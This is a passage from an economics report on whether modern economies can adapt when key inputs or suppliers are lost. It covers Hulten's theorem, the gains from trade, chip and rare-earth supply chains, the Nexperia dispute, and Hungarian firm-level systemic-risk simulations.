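Simon was somewhat lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets between 1900 and 2007, and by a wide margin. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) found the contest roughly even. The results may differ partly because the 2025 analysis counts each metal separately. In a basket, one metal that triples in price outweighs four that fall by a third.

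Ten years is too short to test either man's view. Over more than a century, the prices of these metals have fluctuated but changed little overall, while annual output of copper has grown 40-fold and of nickel 250-fold, according to Our World in Data. This is strong evidence against the idea that we are close to running out, but weaker evidence for Simon's belief that resources keep getting cheaper. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that, of the bet's metals other than tungsten, only copper and nickel cost less in 2024 than in 1900 after inflation.

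Metal prices have since jumped. The World Bank's *Metal prices surge as supply pressures intensify* (2026) reports that the bank's metal price index reached a record in May, before adjusting for inflation, because of war in the Middle East, trouble at large mines and strong demand. The bank expects prices to ease in 2027. Simon would probably have called this a temporary shortage, and he may be right.

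Simon also thought that even scarce, expensive minerals would not be a large danger to "our peacetime standard of living", because they made up so little of the economy. Farming, mining and energy together made up nearly half of American output in 1890 but only 3.7 per cent in 1988, when minerals and energy alone made up 1.6 per cent. His conclusion does not cover war, and it might not hold if an essential input were lost.

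### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that gives Simon's reasoning a precise form. It applies to an economy with competitive markets and no waste. If one producer becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by the size of that drop multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. The same rule works for an input that simply becomes scarcer:

loss of output ≈ input's share of output × proportion of the input lost.

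If an input is worth 3 per cent of output and a tenth of it disappears, the loss is 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent of output.

Suppose a firm pays £100 for a tonne of some chemical. It will keep buying as long as another tonne would bring in more than £100, so the last tonne it buys is worth about £100. Losing that tonne would therefore cost the economy about £100. This holds however many firms use the chemical and however long the chain of products behind it, because the price already reflects both.

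*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats the theorem as a description of the long run, after everyone has adjusted. In its example, a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10 per cent less productive. Some workers move into that industry to make up part of the shortfall, and total output ends up 2 per cent lower. The loss can be smaller if another producer already makes the same thing at the same cost.

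By this arithmetic, it is very hard to make an economy collapse. If ten inputs, each worth 3 per cent of output, all fell by a tenth, output would fall by about 3 per cent, as in a bad recession.

### Why the theorem can fail badly

Losing half its electricity would shut down much of the United States, whereas if half of the retailer Walmart's shops closed, people would mostly shop somewhere else. Yet Hulten's theorem implies that equal setbacks to electricity producers and Walmart should do equal damage, because each has sales of about 4 per cent of American GDP.

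Baqaee and Farhi, who use this comparison, explain that the theorem is accurate only for small changes. Losing the first tonne of an input costs the economy about that tonne's market price. As more disappears, the remaining buyers are the ones who can least do without it, so each further tonne lost costs more.

How fast the cost grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Take an input that starts at 3 per cent of output, hold all other inputs fixed, and let x be the fraction of it that remains. Under the formula economists generally use when σ is constant, output as a fraction of its old level is

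(0.97 + 0.03 × x^(−(1−σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 1 this becomes x^0.03, and at σ = 0 output falls in step with the input.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output lost if the input falls by 10% | Output lost if the input halves | Input's share of output after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 27% | 94% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 100% |

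Losing a tenth of the input does little harm at an elasticity of 0.1 or more, but the damage grows quickly as the elasticity approaches zero. At 0.01, output falls by about 7 per cent. Losing half the input is much worse, even when some substitution is possible. At an elasticity of 0.1, the price of the input rises about 46-fold and output falls by more than a quarter, whereas multiplying 3 per cent by a half would have suggested a loss of 1.5 per cent. The elasticity would probably not stay at 0.1 while the price rose 46-fold, because people would try substitutes that nobody had considered, but they would need time to find them.

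Real elasticities of substitution seem to be low, at least at first. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) draws on evidence that elasticities between intermediate inputs in the United States are mostly below 1. Baqaee and Farhi's main simulation uses 0.5 between labour and intermediate inputs and only 0.001 between different intermediate inputs, based on estimates of how industries respond over a few years at most.

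These figures describe whole industries. Firms within an industry can replace one another much more easily, as rival coffee roasters did after Hurricane Katrina. The theorem therefore tends to overstate the harm from losing a single firm and understate the harm from losing an industry.

The two economists also recalculated the cost of the 1970s oil shocks. Crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world output in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979, so they used the average of the two, 4.7 per cent. They estimated that oil production ended up 13 per cent below its trend:

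- with the old share, 1.8% × 13% = 0.23% of world output
- with the average share, 4.7% × 13% = 0.61% of world output

The rising share of oil made the loss from the shock about 2.6 times as large. But 0.61 per cent is a small loss for the worst oil crisis of the century. The true loss was probably larger, since the calculation leaves out unemployment and lost investment. American output fell by about 3 per cent in the recession of 1973 to 1975, though oil was only one of the causes. In a much bigger shortage the factor would be higher than 2.6, because it grows with the size of the cut.

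How well an economy adapts depends heavily on whether workers can change jobs. Baqaee and Farhi simulated ordinary ups and downs in productivity across 88 American industries over four-year periods. The difficulty of substitution lowered average output by 1.3 per cent when workers were stuck in their industries, but by only about half a per cent when they could move freely.

### Trade as insurance

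Making more of its own goods can leave a country less safe, though many people assume the opposite. A self-sufficient country has no foreign suppliers to turn to when a drought, a strike or a foolish policy hits all its industries at once. Trade carries a risk too, because it encourages countries to specialise, and a country that depends on three industries will suffer if one of them has a bad year.

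*Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2019) compares the two effects using a model of 25 countries and 24 industries from 1972 to 2007. Firms in the model commit workers to an industry before they know how productive the year will be, then buy inputs wherever they are cheapest. Compared with a second run in which trade costs stayed at their early-1970s level, the fall in trade costs made national incomes 36 per cent less volatile on average. Specialisation made incomes more volatile in just over half the countries, but the stabilising effect of having foreign buyers and suppliers was on average eight times as large.

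A simple example shows when this works. Suppose a country's own supply of a product typically swings by 10 per cent from year to year. If it buys half from a foreign supplier that is equally variable but whose good and bad years are unrelated to its own, the typical swing in the total falls to about 7 per cent. If the two supplies have a correlation of 0.9, the swing is 9.7 per cent, and trade hardly helps. If the foreign supply is independent but twice as variable, the swing rises to 11 per cent, and the country would have had a steadier supply on its own. Caselli and colleagues state the same conditions, that trading partners' shocks must not be too large or too closely linked.

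Direct evidence is mixed. Caselli and colleagues list several studies that found openness reduces volatility, including one of India in which poor rains did less damage to incomes as the railways spread, and about as many that found the opposite, including di Giovanni and Levchenko (2009). The model separates cause from coincidence better than most of these studies, but it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between inputs from different industries, so no input is essential in the strict sense. It also stops in 2007 because it leaves out the forces behind the financial crisis. It is good evidence that trade smooths out ordinary bad years, but poor evidence about the rare, general breakdown that worries Manheim.

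### The cost of bringing production home

The OECD estimated in its 2025 review of supply chains that world trade would fall by more than 18 per cent and world output by more than 5 per cent if governments pushed firms to replace foreign suppliers with domestic ones. Each member country would lose between 3.2 and 13.1 per cent of its GDP, according to the speech that launched the review. Canada and the United Kingdom would be among the hardest hit, China and India would be among the least affected, and no country in the model would gain, according to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*.

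Output would also become less stable in more than half of the economies. Countries would be less exposed to foreign shocks but less able to use imports to offset domestic ones, which the OECD found often do more damage.

However, "more than half" is only a modest majority, and the result depends heavily on the kind of shock. In an earlier exercise of this type that Van Tongeren (2020) describes, the shock was a 10 per cent change in the cost of trade between one region and all other regions. A country can cope with that by paying a bit more. A blockade or war that stopped deliveries altogether would be much harder to cope with.

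Relocation might still be worth its cost as insurance against something worse. If it cost 5 per cent of output every year and completely prevented a disaster that would destroy half of one year's output, it would break even only if the disaster would otherwise happen once a decade. If the disaster would halve output for thirty years, relocation would break even at one disaster in 300 years. The OECD figures are therefore a strong argument against relocation as protection against recessions, but a weaker one if a lasting collapse is at all likely. Even then, stockpiling a few essential inputs or paying for a second source of them would usually be cheaper than moving everything. The OECD itself recommends more varied suppliers, such as Latin America and Africa for minerals and India for medicines.

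### What adaptation depends on

People who expect collapse rarely deny that these adjustments happen, but doubt they would happen in time, or at all, in a large enough crisis.

Firms might fail before they had adjusted. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that can't immediately change what they use or make. Hulten's theorem holds again in the long run, but before then a firm that can't produce may default on its debts and pass its losses on to others. Economists can answer that a bankrupt factory is still standing and a new owner can restart it, which is a good answer when credit is available and the workers haven't scattered. Korowicz's banking crisis is frightening mainly because it removes the credit. Physical damage also takes a long time to repair. The World Bank expects disrupted output at Indonesia's huge Grasberg copper mine to recover only gradually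 through late 2027.

Stocks could cover such gaps, and Simon expected speculators to build them. That works when traders can see a shortage coming. But a trader who stores grain against a once-in-fifty-years disaster must pay for decades of storage, and when the disaster comes the government may cap the price or seize the grain. The problem is worse if, as Manheim argues, firms also buy too little spare capacity. Governments can hold the stocks instead, as many do with oil, but few hold comparable stocks of machine parts or industrial chemicals.

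Adaptation also needs prices that can move and people who can pay them. Capping prices to protect the poor weakens the incentive to use less, though governments can ration supplies or pay people to cut back. When prices rise freely, the poor may go without. People starved in the worst famines because they couldn't afford the food, although Simon observes that some was always for sale and takes this as a sign that supplies never run out completely. The world economy could adapt to a fertiliser shortage in a similar way, with rich farmers outbidding poor ones, and the damage would hardly show in total output. Governments that ban exports to keep prices down at home make things worse for the people abroad who depended on those exports.

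Finally, economies can replace missing goods only if another supplier remains. The number of products that countries buy from only a few suppliers rose by half between the late 1990s and the early 2020s, according to the OECD, almost entirely because of countries outside its membership. China's contribution to this concentration grew from 5 to 30 per cent, while that of the United States, Germany and Japan together fell from 30 to 15 per cent. Suppliers can also fail at the same time. The World Bank warns that copper and nickel producers could run short of sulphuric acid because the war has disrupted supplies from the Middle East while China has restricted exports. Production of the main industrial metals fell in early 2026 but was far from stopping.

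The oil shocks of the 1970s were mild by this standard, because about 87 per cent of the expected oil was still available and other industries kept working. Britain developed North Sea oil with much help from American oil companies and their engineers, who would have been much harder to hire if the United States had also been short of steel, credit and electricity.

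## How much production depends on imports and sole suppliers

Some of the equipment for making advanced computer chips comes from a single company, which makes chips a difficult example for the view that economies can adapt to losing a supplier.

### From quartz to silicon

A chip starts as very pure silicon. Manufacturers melt the silicon in a quartz bowl called a crucible, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a cylinder, which they slice into discs called wafers. The melt is hotter than 1,400°C and picks up impurities from the crucible, so the quartz has to be extremely pure too. Spruce Pine in North Carolina supplies roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the quartz for these crucibles, according to the American Ceramic Society. Two companies produce it there.

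Hunterbrook quotes an industry expert in Ed Conway's book *Material World* who thought that losing both North Carolina mines could end the world's production of chips and solar panels within six months. According to TechSpot's *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer*, the business professor Ethan Mollick guessed that disruption would be "pretty catastrophic" for a few years while people scaled up alternatives.

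Hurricane Helene shut down both companies on 26 September 2024. Goodin (2025), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports for the US Geological Survey that the damage was minor and both were back at full capacity in October. TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene and the Great Quartz Shortage Threat* adds that even the worst earlier supply shocks had no material effect on the chip industry's annual sales growth. However, we can infer little from a stoppage of a few weeks about the effects of one lasting years.

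For a permanent loss, the price of substitutes is a better guide. Goodin (2026) says that most uses of this quartz have no economic substitute, but artificially grown quartz can replace it at a higher price. It costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with about $12 for the best natural quartz. Suppose a crucible weighs 50 kilograms and holds enough silicon for 1,000 wafers. Making it from artificial quartz would cost about $10,000, or $10 a wafer, and a finished wafer of advanced chips sells for more than $10,000. Chip makers would pay that, so the delay would come from building enough plants to grow the quartz. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce some of the natural quartz. In 2025 China announced large new deposits, though early tests found them slightly less pure than Spruce Pine's. A year or two of severe shortage seems more likely than the end of chipmaking.

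Five companies make most of the world's wafers. The two largest, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese and have about half the market between them.

### Gases and coatings

Chip factories also need neon for the lasers in many of their printing machines, and helium for cooling. Much of the helium comes from Qatar. Before 2022, two companies in Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production when Russia invaded. Chip factories kept running on stocks and recycled neon while producers in China and South Korea increased their output.

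Japanese companies make about 90 per cent of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a factory print a pattern on a wafer. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of the most advanced photoresists and of hydrogen fluoride, which etches the silicon. South Korean factories kept running. Samsung bought photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and local firms learned to purify more of the hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by more than four-fifths in two years. This is good evidence that a rich country can replace a difficult chemical quickly, but Japan granted some licences, and the Belgian plant used Japanese know-how.

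### The only maker of the machines

The most advanced chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). They usually cost €170 million to €200 million each, and the newest type costs about €350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Inside each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin gives off EUV light, which extremely smooth mirrors direct onto the wafer.

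ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. For many parts it has only one supplier, because developing a second would cost too much. All its optics come from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and ASML says it would in effect have to stop doing business if Zeiss couldn't make them for a long time.

ASML and its partners took about twenty years to get from early research to machines that factories could rely on. A newcomer would at least know that it can be done. In December 2025, journalists reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030. A team starting without such engineers would probably need more than ten years.

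If ASML disappeared, though, factories could keep using their existing machines until spare parts ran out. They could also fall back on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which Canon and Nikon sell too. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, used this older technology to make the processors in the leading phones of 2018. Losing EUV for good would be technological regress, but only to about the level of those phones.

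### Making and packaging the chip

In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 72.5 per cent of the revenue of the world's foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Samsung earned 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, puts TSMC's share at 44 per cent of a broader market that includes packaging and companies that make their own chips.

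Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC in making the most advanced chips. Both had products with 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, on the market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung's foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's, so doubling its output would replace only a small part of what TSMC makes. A new factory takes three to five years to build and bring up to speed, as TSMC's did in Arizona.

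The last step is to mount the processor in a package, often next to its memory. TSMC does most of this for AI chips too, but the Taiwanese firms ASE and SPIL have taken overflow orders, and analysts expected the industry's capacity for advanced packaging to double in 2026, according to SemiMedia. If an industry can double its capacity in a year, losing one packaging plant would not delay production for long.

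| Stage | Capable suppliers | Main locations | Market share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible quartz | 2 large | United States | 70–90% | 1–2 years |
| Neon | Several | China, South Korea, Ukraine | Ukraine about 50% before 2022 | Under a year |
| Wafers | 5 large | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 2 Japanese firms about 50% | 2–3 years |
| Photoresist | About 5 | Japan | About 90% | 2–5 years |
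| EUV machines | 1 | Netherlands | 100% | 10 years or more |
| Advanced fabrication | 3 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC 72.5% of all foundry revenue | 3–5 years |
| Advanced packaging | About 5 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC over half | 1–3 years |

The times in the last column are rough estimates, and each assumes that every other stage still works. For example, a company trying to build new EUV machines would need chips, lasers and precision tools. If several stages failed together, the delay could be much longer than the longest of these times.

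### Rare earths and the car industry

Car makers learned in 2025 how much they depend on cheap but very strong magnets made with some of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China mines about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refines over 90 per cent and makes almost 95 per cent of the finished magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Twenty years ago it made only about half of the magnets.

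On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Some companies had stocks to last only a few weeks or months. By early June, European parts makers had closed several production lines and had received only a quarter of the hundreds of licences they had requested, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth export curbs hit the auto industry worldwide* (2025). Ford temporarily shut a production line in Chicago, S&P Global (2025) reports. The effects at BMW, Suzuki and Ford ranged from minor supplier delays to month-long halts for particular models, according to Wood Mackenzie.

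An electric car contains about half a kilogram of rare earths and a petrol car half that, according to figures in the Deccan Herald. At an assumed price of $100 a kilogram, an electric car needs $50 worth. The IEA found that after the controls, European prices rose to as much as six times Chinese ones, which would raise the bill to as much as $300. Car makers would have paid that to keep a factory open, but without a licence they couldn't buy the magnets at any price.

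China and the United States ended the shortage by agreeing on a simpler licensing process for American car makers. By early July China was approving licences for the industry, and exports recovered over the following months. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after a summit. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules still apply, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes.

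The rare earth shortage ended too soon to show how long adaptation would take. In June 2025 a German importer told Reuters that an agreement with China was the only solution for the next three years. That may have been slightly too pessimistic. BMW already had a main motor without magnets, though it still needed rare earths for small motors such as those in windscreen wipers. The Australian company Lynas began refining small amounts of two of the restricted metals in Malaysia that summer. ASML had started preparing for restrictions in early 2024 and saw no material effect on its customers.

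### Nexperia

A few months later, many of the same car makers ran short of very simple chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes diodes and transistors that each do one job, such as switching a current on and off. A car may contain hundreds of them. Nexperia has only about 5 per cent of world sales of such chips to the car industry by value, but a much larger share by number because its chips are so cheap, according to Automotive Report's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling. Here's what to know*.

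At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the chipmaker Nexperia on national security grounds. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plants. Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that cut, packaged and tested the chips.

Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico in late October and cut production in the United States and Canada. The Mexican factory reopened on 19 November, according to Nation Thailand's *8 Japan automakers' global production falls 1.5 % in October* (2025). Honda's worldwide output in November was 33.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the combined output of the eight large Japanese car makers fell by 6.4 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers' Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* (2025).

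Honda also cut its sales forecast for the year by 280,000 cars, according to Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025). At $25,000 each, those cars would be worth $7 billion, while Nexperia's sales to all its customers are about $2 billion a year. Weak demand in Asia explains some of the cut, but even half the cut would be worth more than Nexperia's annual sales.

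China began exempting some of the chips from its ban on 1 November, again after talks with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. Honda still planned further pauses in Japan and China around the new year, about two months after the exemptions began.

The dispute over who controls Nexperia continues, and the company has in effect split in two. The Chinese half can't get European wafers. Its head told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026) that it began looking for other wafers in late 2025, started trial production with a Chinese supplier's in July and August 2026, and expects to make all three of its main product lines entirely within China by the end of the year. The Dutch half, which can't use the Chinese plants, is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Evertiq's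 *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Honda had trouble within a month, but if these accounts are right, replacing a missing half of the business takes a bit over a year for simple chips, even while everything else still works.

### Transformers and memory chips

Large power transformers are in short supply even without an embargo. They change the voltage of electricity between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Each can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. The average wait for transformers of all kinds had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120. Perhaps a dozen companies make most of the largest units, mainly in Europe, South Korea, Japan and China, and the United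 States imports about four-fifths of those it buys.

A power grid can cope with losing a few transformers. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 at a substation in California, and the power company sent electricity by other routes and repaired them within a month. Ukraine has replaced some of the transformers that Russia bombed with used ones from Lithuania. But if a war or a solar storm destroyed hundreds in several countries at once, there would be few spares to borrow, and the factories that make them already have years of orders to fill. This may be a more serious weakness than anything in the chip supply chain, because chip factories need electricity too.

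Memory chips have been scarce since late 2025 because demand from AI data centres is so high. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make over 90 per cent of the main type, DRAM. They had added little capacity since prices slumped in 2023. By the end of 2025, prices were at their highest for at least a decade, according to ASML. New factories take two or three years to build, and they now also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

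Android Authority reported in December 2026 that IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent. IDC also expects manufacturers to make about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The people who go without will be those who would have bought the cheapest phones.

### What economists think trade is worth

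To measure the value of trade, economists often ask how much income a country would lose if it stopped trading for good. A well-known formula needs only two numbers. One is λ, the share of a country's spending that goes on domestic goods. The other is the trade elasticity ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If importing becomes 1 per cent more expensive, imports fall by about ε per cent relative to domestic sales. The share of income lost is then

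1 − λ^(1/ε).

About 93 per cent of American spending goes on domestic goods, and 5 is a common value for ε. These values give a loss of 1 − 0.93^(1/5), or about 1.4 per cent.

The formula comes from comparing the price of domestic goods, p, with the cost of living, P, which includes imports. In the models behind it, λ = (p/P)^(−ε), so p/P = λ^(−1/ε). With these numbers p/P is about 1.015, so living on domestic goods alone would cost about 1.5 per cent more. Wages move with the price of domestic goods, so p/P also measures what wages can buy. Without trade it falls to 1, and people lose 1.4 per cent of their original income. Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012 that several quite different models of trade lead to this formula.

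The result depends heavily on ε:

| Trade elasticity (ε) | Income lost if imports are 7% of spending |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 52% |

Christoph Boehm, Andrei Levchenko and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar estimated in 2023 that the trade elasticity is only about 0.76 in the year after a tariff changes, and about 2 in the long run. With an elasticity of 0.76, the formula would give a loss of about 9 per cent, but this is a rough guide at best because the formula describes an economy that has finished adjusting.

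The formula also treats all goods as a single good. Suppose a country makes everything it needs in most industries, but only 30 per cent in one industry that accounts for a tenth of spending. It still makes 93 per cent of what it buys, so the simple formula gives a loss of 1.4 per cent. Treating that industry separately raises the loss to 1 − 0.3^(0.1/5), or 2.4 per cent, because the country makes so little of what it needs there. Intermediate goods also increase the loss. Without imported steel, domestic cars and machines become more expensive, and so does whatever people make with the machines. If intermediate goods make up half of firms' costs, the exponent in the simple formula doubles, and the loss rises from 1.4 to 2.9 per cent.

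*Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2014) applies these steps to real data. Its estimate for the United States is 1.8 per cent with a single industry, 4.4 per cent with many industries, and 8.3 per cent when intermediate goods are also included. The average across the countries studied rises from about 4 per cent to about 15 and then about 27 per cent.

Ralph Ossa showed in *Why Trade Matters After All* (2015) that differences between industries matter even more than this suggests. If two industries of equal size have elasticities of 1 and 9, the average elasticity is 5, so the simple formula uses an exponent of 1/5. But the correct exponent is the average of 1/1 and 1/9, or 0.56, which raises the estimated loss from 1.4 to 4 per cent. A few industries in which foreign goods are hard to replace account for most of the harm. In Ossa's data, allowing for these differences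 made the estimated gains from trade about three times as large.

A world split into rival blocs would lose less than one in which every country stood alone, because trade would continue within each bloc. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), by Shekhar Aiyar and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, estimates that trade restrictions would reduce world output by 0.2 to 7 per cent in the long run, depending on how severe the split was. If countries also stopped sharing technology, some could lose up to 12 per cent of their output. That is about half the share the United States lost in the Great Depression, but the loss would be permanent.

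### Why engineers and economists disagree

An engineer who traces the parts of a chip might conclude that losing one Dutch company would be a catastrophe, while an economist might estimate that ending all American trade would cost 8 per cent of income. They differ largely because the engineer is thinking of next month, when there is no other machine to buy, and the economist is thinking perhaps ten or twenty years ahead, when somebody has built one. The Nexperia dispute supports both views. Honda lost a third of its output in one month, but a year later both halves of Nexperia were well on the way to replacing what they had lost.

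The economists' numbers also depend on how finely they divide the economy. If a country makes none of some product, λ for that product is zero, and the formula with many industries gives a loss of 100 per cent, whether the product is an EUV machine or a brand of champagne. Economists avoid this absurd result by using broad categories such as "machinery", which includes both EUV machines and lawnmowers, and every large country makes some machinery. A broad category is reasonable for champagne, since people can drink something else, but using one for EUV machines means assuming that a country able to make lawnmowers could also make EUV machines at a higher cost.

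That assumption about knowledge seems to be the main weakness in the economic estimates. The formula keeps a country's technology fixed when trade stops, so its workers are as productive as before, apart from the cost of their inputs. It leaves out tacit knowledge that exists only abroad and new ideas that would no longer arrive. The engineers make the opposite mistake when they treat today's suppliers as permanent. ASML is the only source of EUV machines because its machines work well and a rival would cost billions, and both conditions would change if ASML disappeared.

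### Could any country make everything itself?

No country could now make the most advanced chips alone. The United States has Spruce Pine's quartz, Intel's factories and the American plants of several toolmakers, but it relies on Japanese chemicals and on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML couldn't build those machines without German mirrors, and it also manufactures in California and Connecticut. Japan is strong in materials but is only now returning to leading-edge production.

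China comes closest to covering the whole chain. It has large chip makers, its own toolmakers and most of the world's rare-earth refining, and SMIC has made fairly advanced chips without EUV. It still imports a lot of equipment, and Chinese customers accounted for 29 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025. If the Shenzhen prototype leads to a reliable machine, China might be able to make advanced chips on its own in the 2030s, probably a generation or two behind the leaders and at a higher cost.

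Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated in 2021 that building a complete chip supply chain in every major region would take at least $1 trillion of investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. World chip sales were $631 billion in 2024, so a 50 per cent price increase would cost about $315 billion a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of world output. The world could afford that as insurance, but the estimate assumes that each region can obtain the know-how.

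Self-sufficiency in older technology is a more realistic aim. Most of the chips in power stations, tractors and hospital equipment are much less advanced than the newest ones, and a large industrial country could probably learn to make adequate versions within several years if it already had the chipmaking machines or could still buy them. It would have slower phones and much less AI, but it could keep supplying electricity if it also had enough power transformers.

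## How far one firm's failure spreads

Car makers discovered how much they relied on Nexperia only when its deliveries stopped. Some researchers are trying to find such firms in advance by mapping the sales between all the firms in a country, then simulating the shutdown of each firm in turn. Their work bears on one of Manheim's conditions for collapse, that failures trigger one another, but the results depend heavily on how well the simulated firms can cope.

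### A map made from tax records

In some countries, firms report the value added tax on their sales to each business customer, so the tax office can see who buys from whom. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used anonymised records of this kind from Hungary. They calculated the value of each sale by dividing the tax by the tax rate. At Hungary's standard rate of 27 per cent, a tax payment of 27,000 forints means a sale worth 100,000. After dropping one-off purchases, they had a network of 91,595 firms for 2017.

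The records show how much a firm sold but not what it sold. Diem and colleagues assume that each firm makes one product, and they infer the product from the firm's industry, using 615 categories. This is rather crude. For example, makers of electronic components all fall into one category, but most pairs of them had no supplying industry in common.

### How the simulation works

The researchers calculate each firm's economic systemic risk index (ESRI), the share of the whole network's output that would disappear if that firm shut.

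The calculation sets the firm's output to zero and works out how much its customers lose, which depends on whether they need its product. In the version that Diem and colleagues consider realistic, manufacturers, farms and builders can't operate without the physical goods they buy, but they can manage for a while without services such as consulting. Shops and service firms have no essential inputs, since a hairdresser, for example, can still cut hair without shampoo.

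When a firm runs short of several essential inputs, the worst shortage determines its output. A factory with 10 per cent too little steel and 30 per cent too little glass loses 30 per cent of its output, not 40. Losses from shortages of non-essential inputs do add up, each weighted by how much the firm spends on that input.

Customers can also look for another supplier, and the simulation assumes that small suppliers are easier to replace than big ones. For an essential input, the loss that passes to a customer is

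supplier's share of the customer's input × fraction of output the supplier has lost × supplier's market share.

Suppose a supplier provides half of a factory's glass, has 10 per cent of the glass market and loses a fifth of its output. The factory then loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of its output. If the factory could not replace the supplier, it would lose 10 per cent.

The market share in this formula changes as failures spread, because it is the supplier's normal sales divided by what its whole industry can still produce. A supplier with 5 per cent of a healthy market is easy to replace. If shortages cut the industry's output to 5 per cent of normal, the same supplier counts as having the entire market, and its customers cannot make up the loss elsewhere.

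Losses also pass the other way, from customers to suppliers. If a customer that takes 30 per cent of a supplier's sales shuts down, the supplier loses 30 per cent of its output, and the simulation doesn't let it find new buyers. Each firm ends up with whichever loss is larger, the one from missing inputs or the one from missing orders. The computer repeats these steps until no firm's output changes by more than 1 per cent, and then adds up the damage:

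ESRI = Σ(s_j × x_j) / Σ s_j,

where s_j is firm j's normal sales to other firms and x_j is the fraction of its output that it has lost. Because sales count intermediate goods more than once, an ESRI of 23 per cent is not quite a 23 per cent fall in GDP.

### Thirty-two firms in Hungary

According to these calculations, 99.8 per cent of Hungarian firms would each reduce output by less than 1 per cent if they failed. But 32 firms, or 0.035 per cent of the total, each put about 23 per cent of output at risk.

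The 32 firms have nearly the same ESRI because they depend on one another. About two-thirds of them form a core whose members supply each other with essential goods, so if one stops, they all stop. The rest sell something essential to the core, so even the small firms among them can do nearly as much damage by failing as the large ones. The largest of the 32 firms is roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

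Diem and colleagues say this contradicts Hulten's theorem, which implies that a firm's importance depends on its sales. But size predicts ESRI quite well for most firms, and the theorem is about the long run, which the simulation doesn't cover.

The figure of 23 per cent also depends on a rough guess about which inputs manufacturers can manage without. Diem and colleagues found 66 firms that each put about 42 per cent of output at risk when they treated every input as essential, but no high-risk group when they treated every input as non-essential. Only 20 of the 32 firms in the 2016 high-risk group were still in it a year later.

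In the simulation, the average Hungarian firm has an ESRI of 0.018 per cent but produces only about 0.0011 per cent of the combined output of the 91,595 firms. The average simulated loss is therefore about 16 times the average firm's own output. The 32 riskiest firms account for nearly half of that average loss.

### Two failures at once in Ecuador

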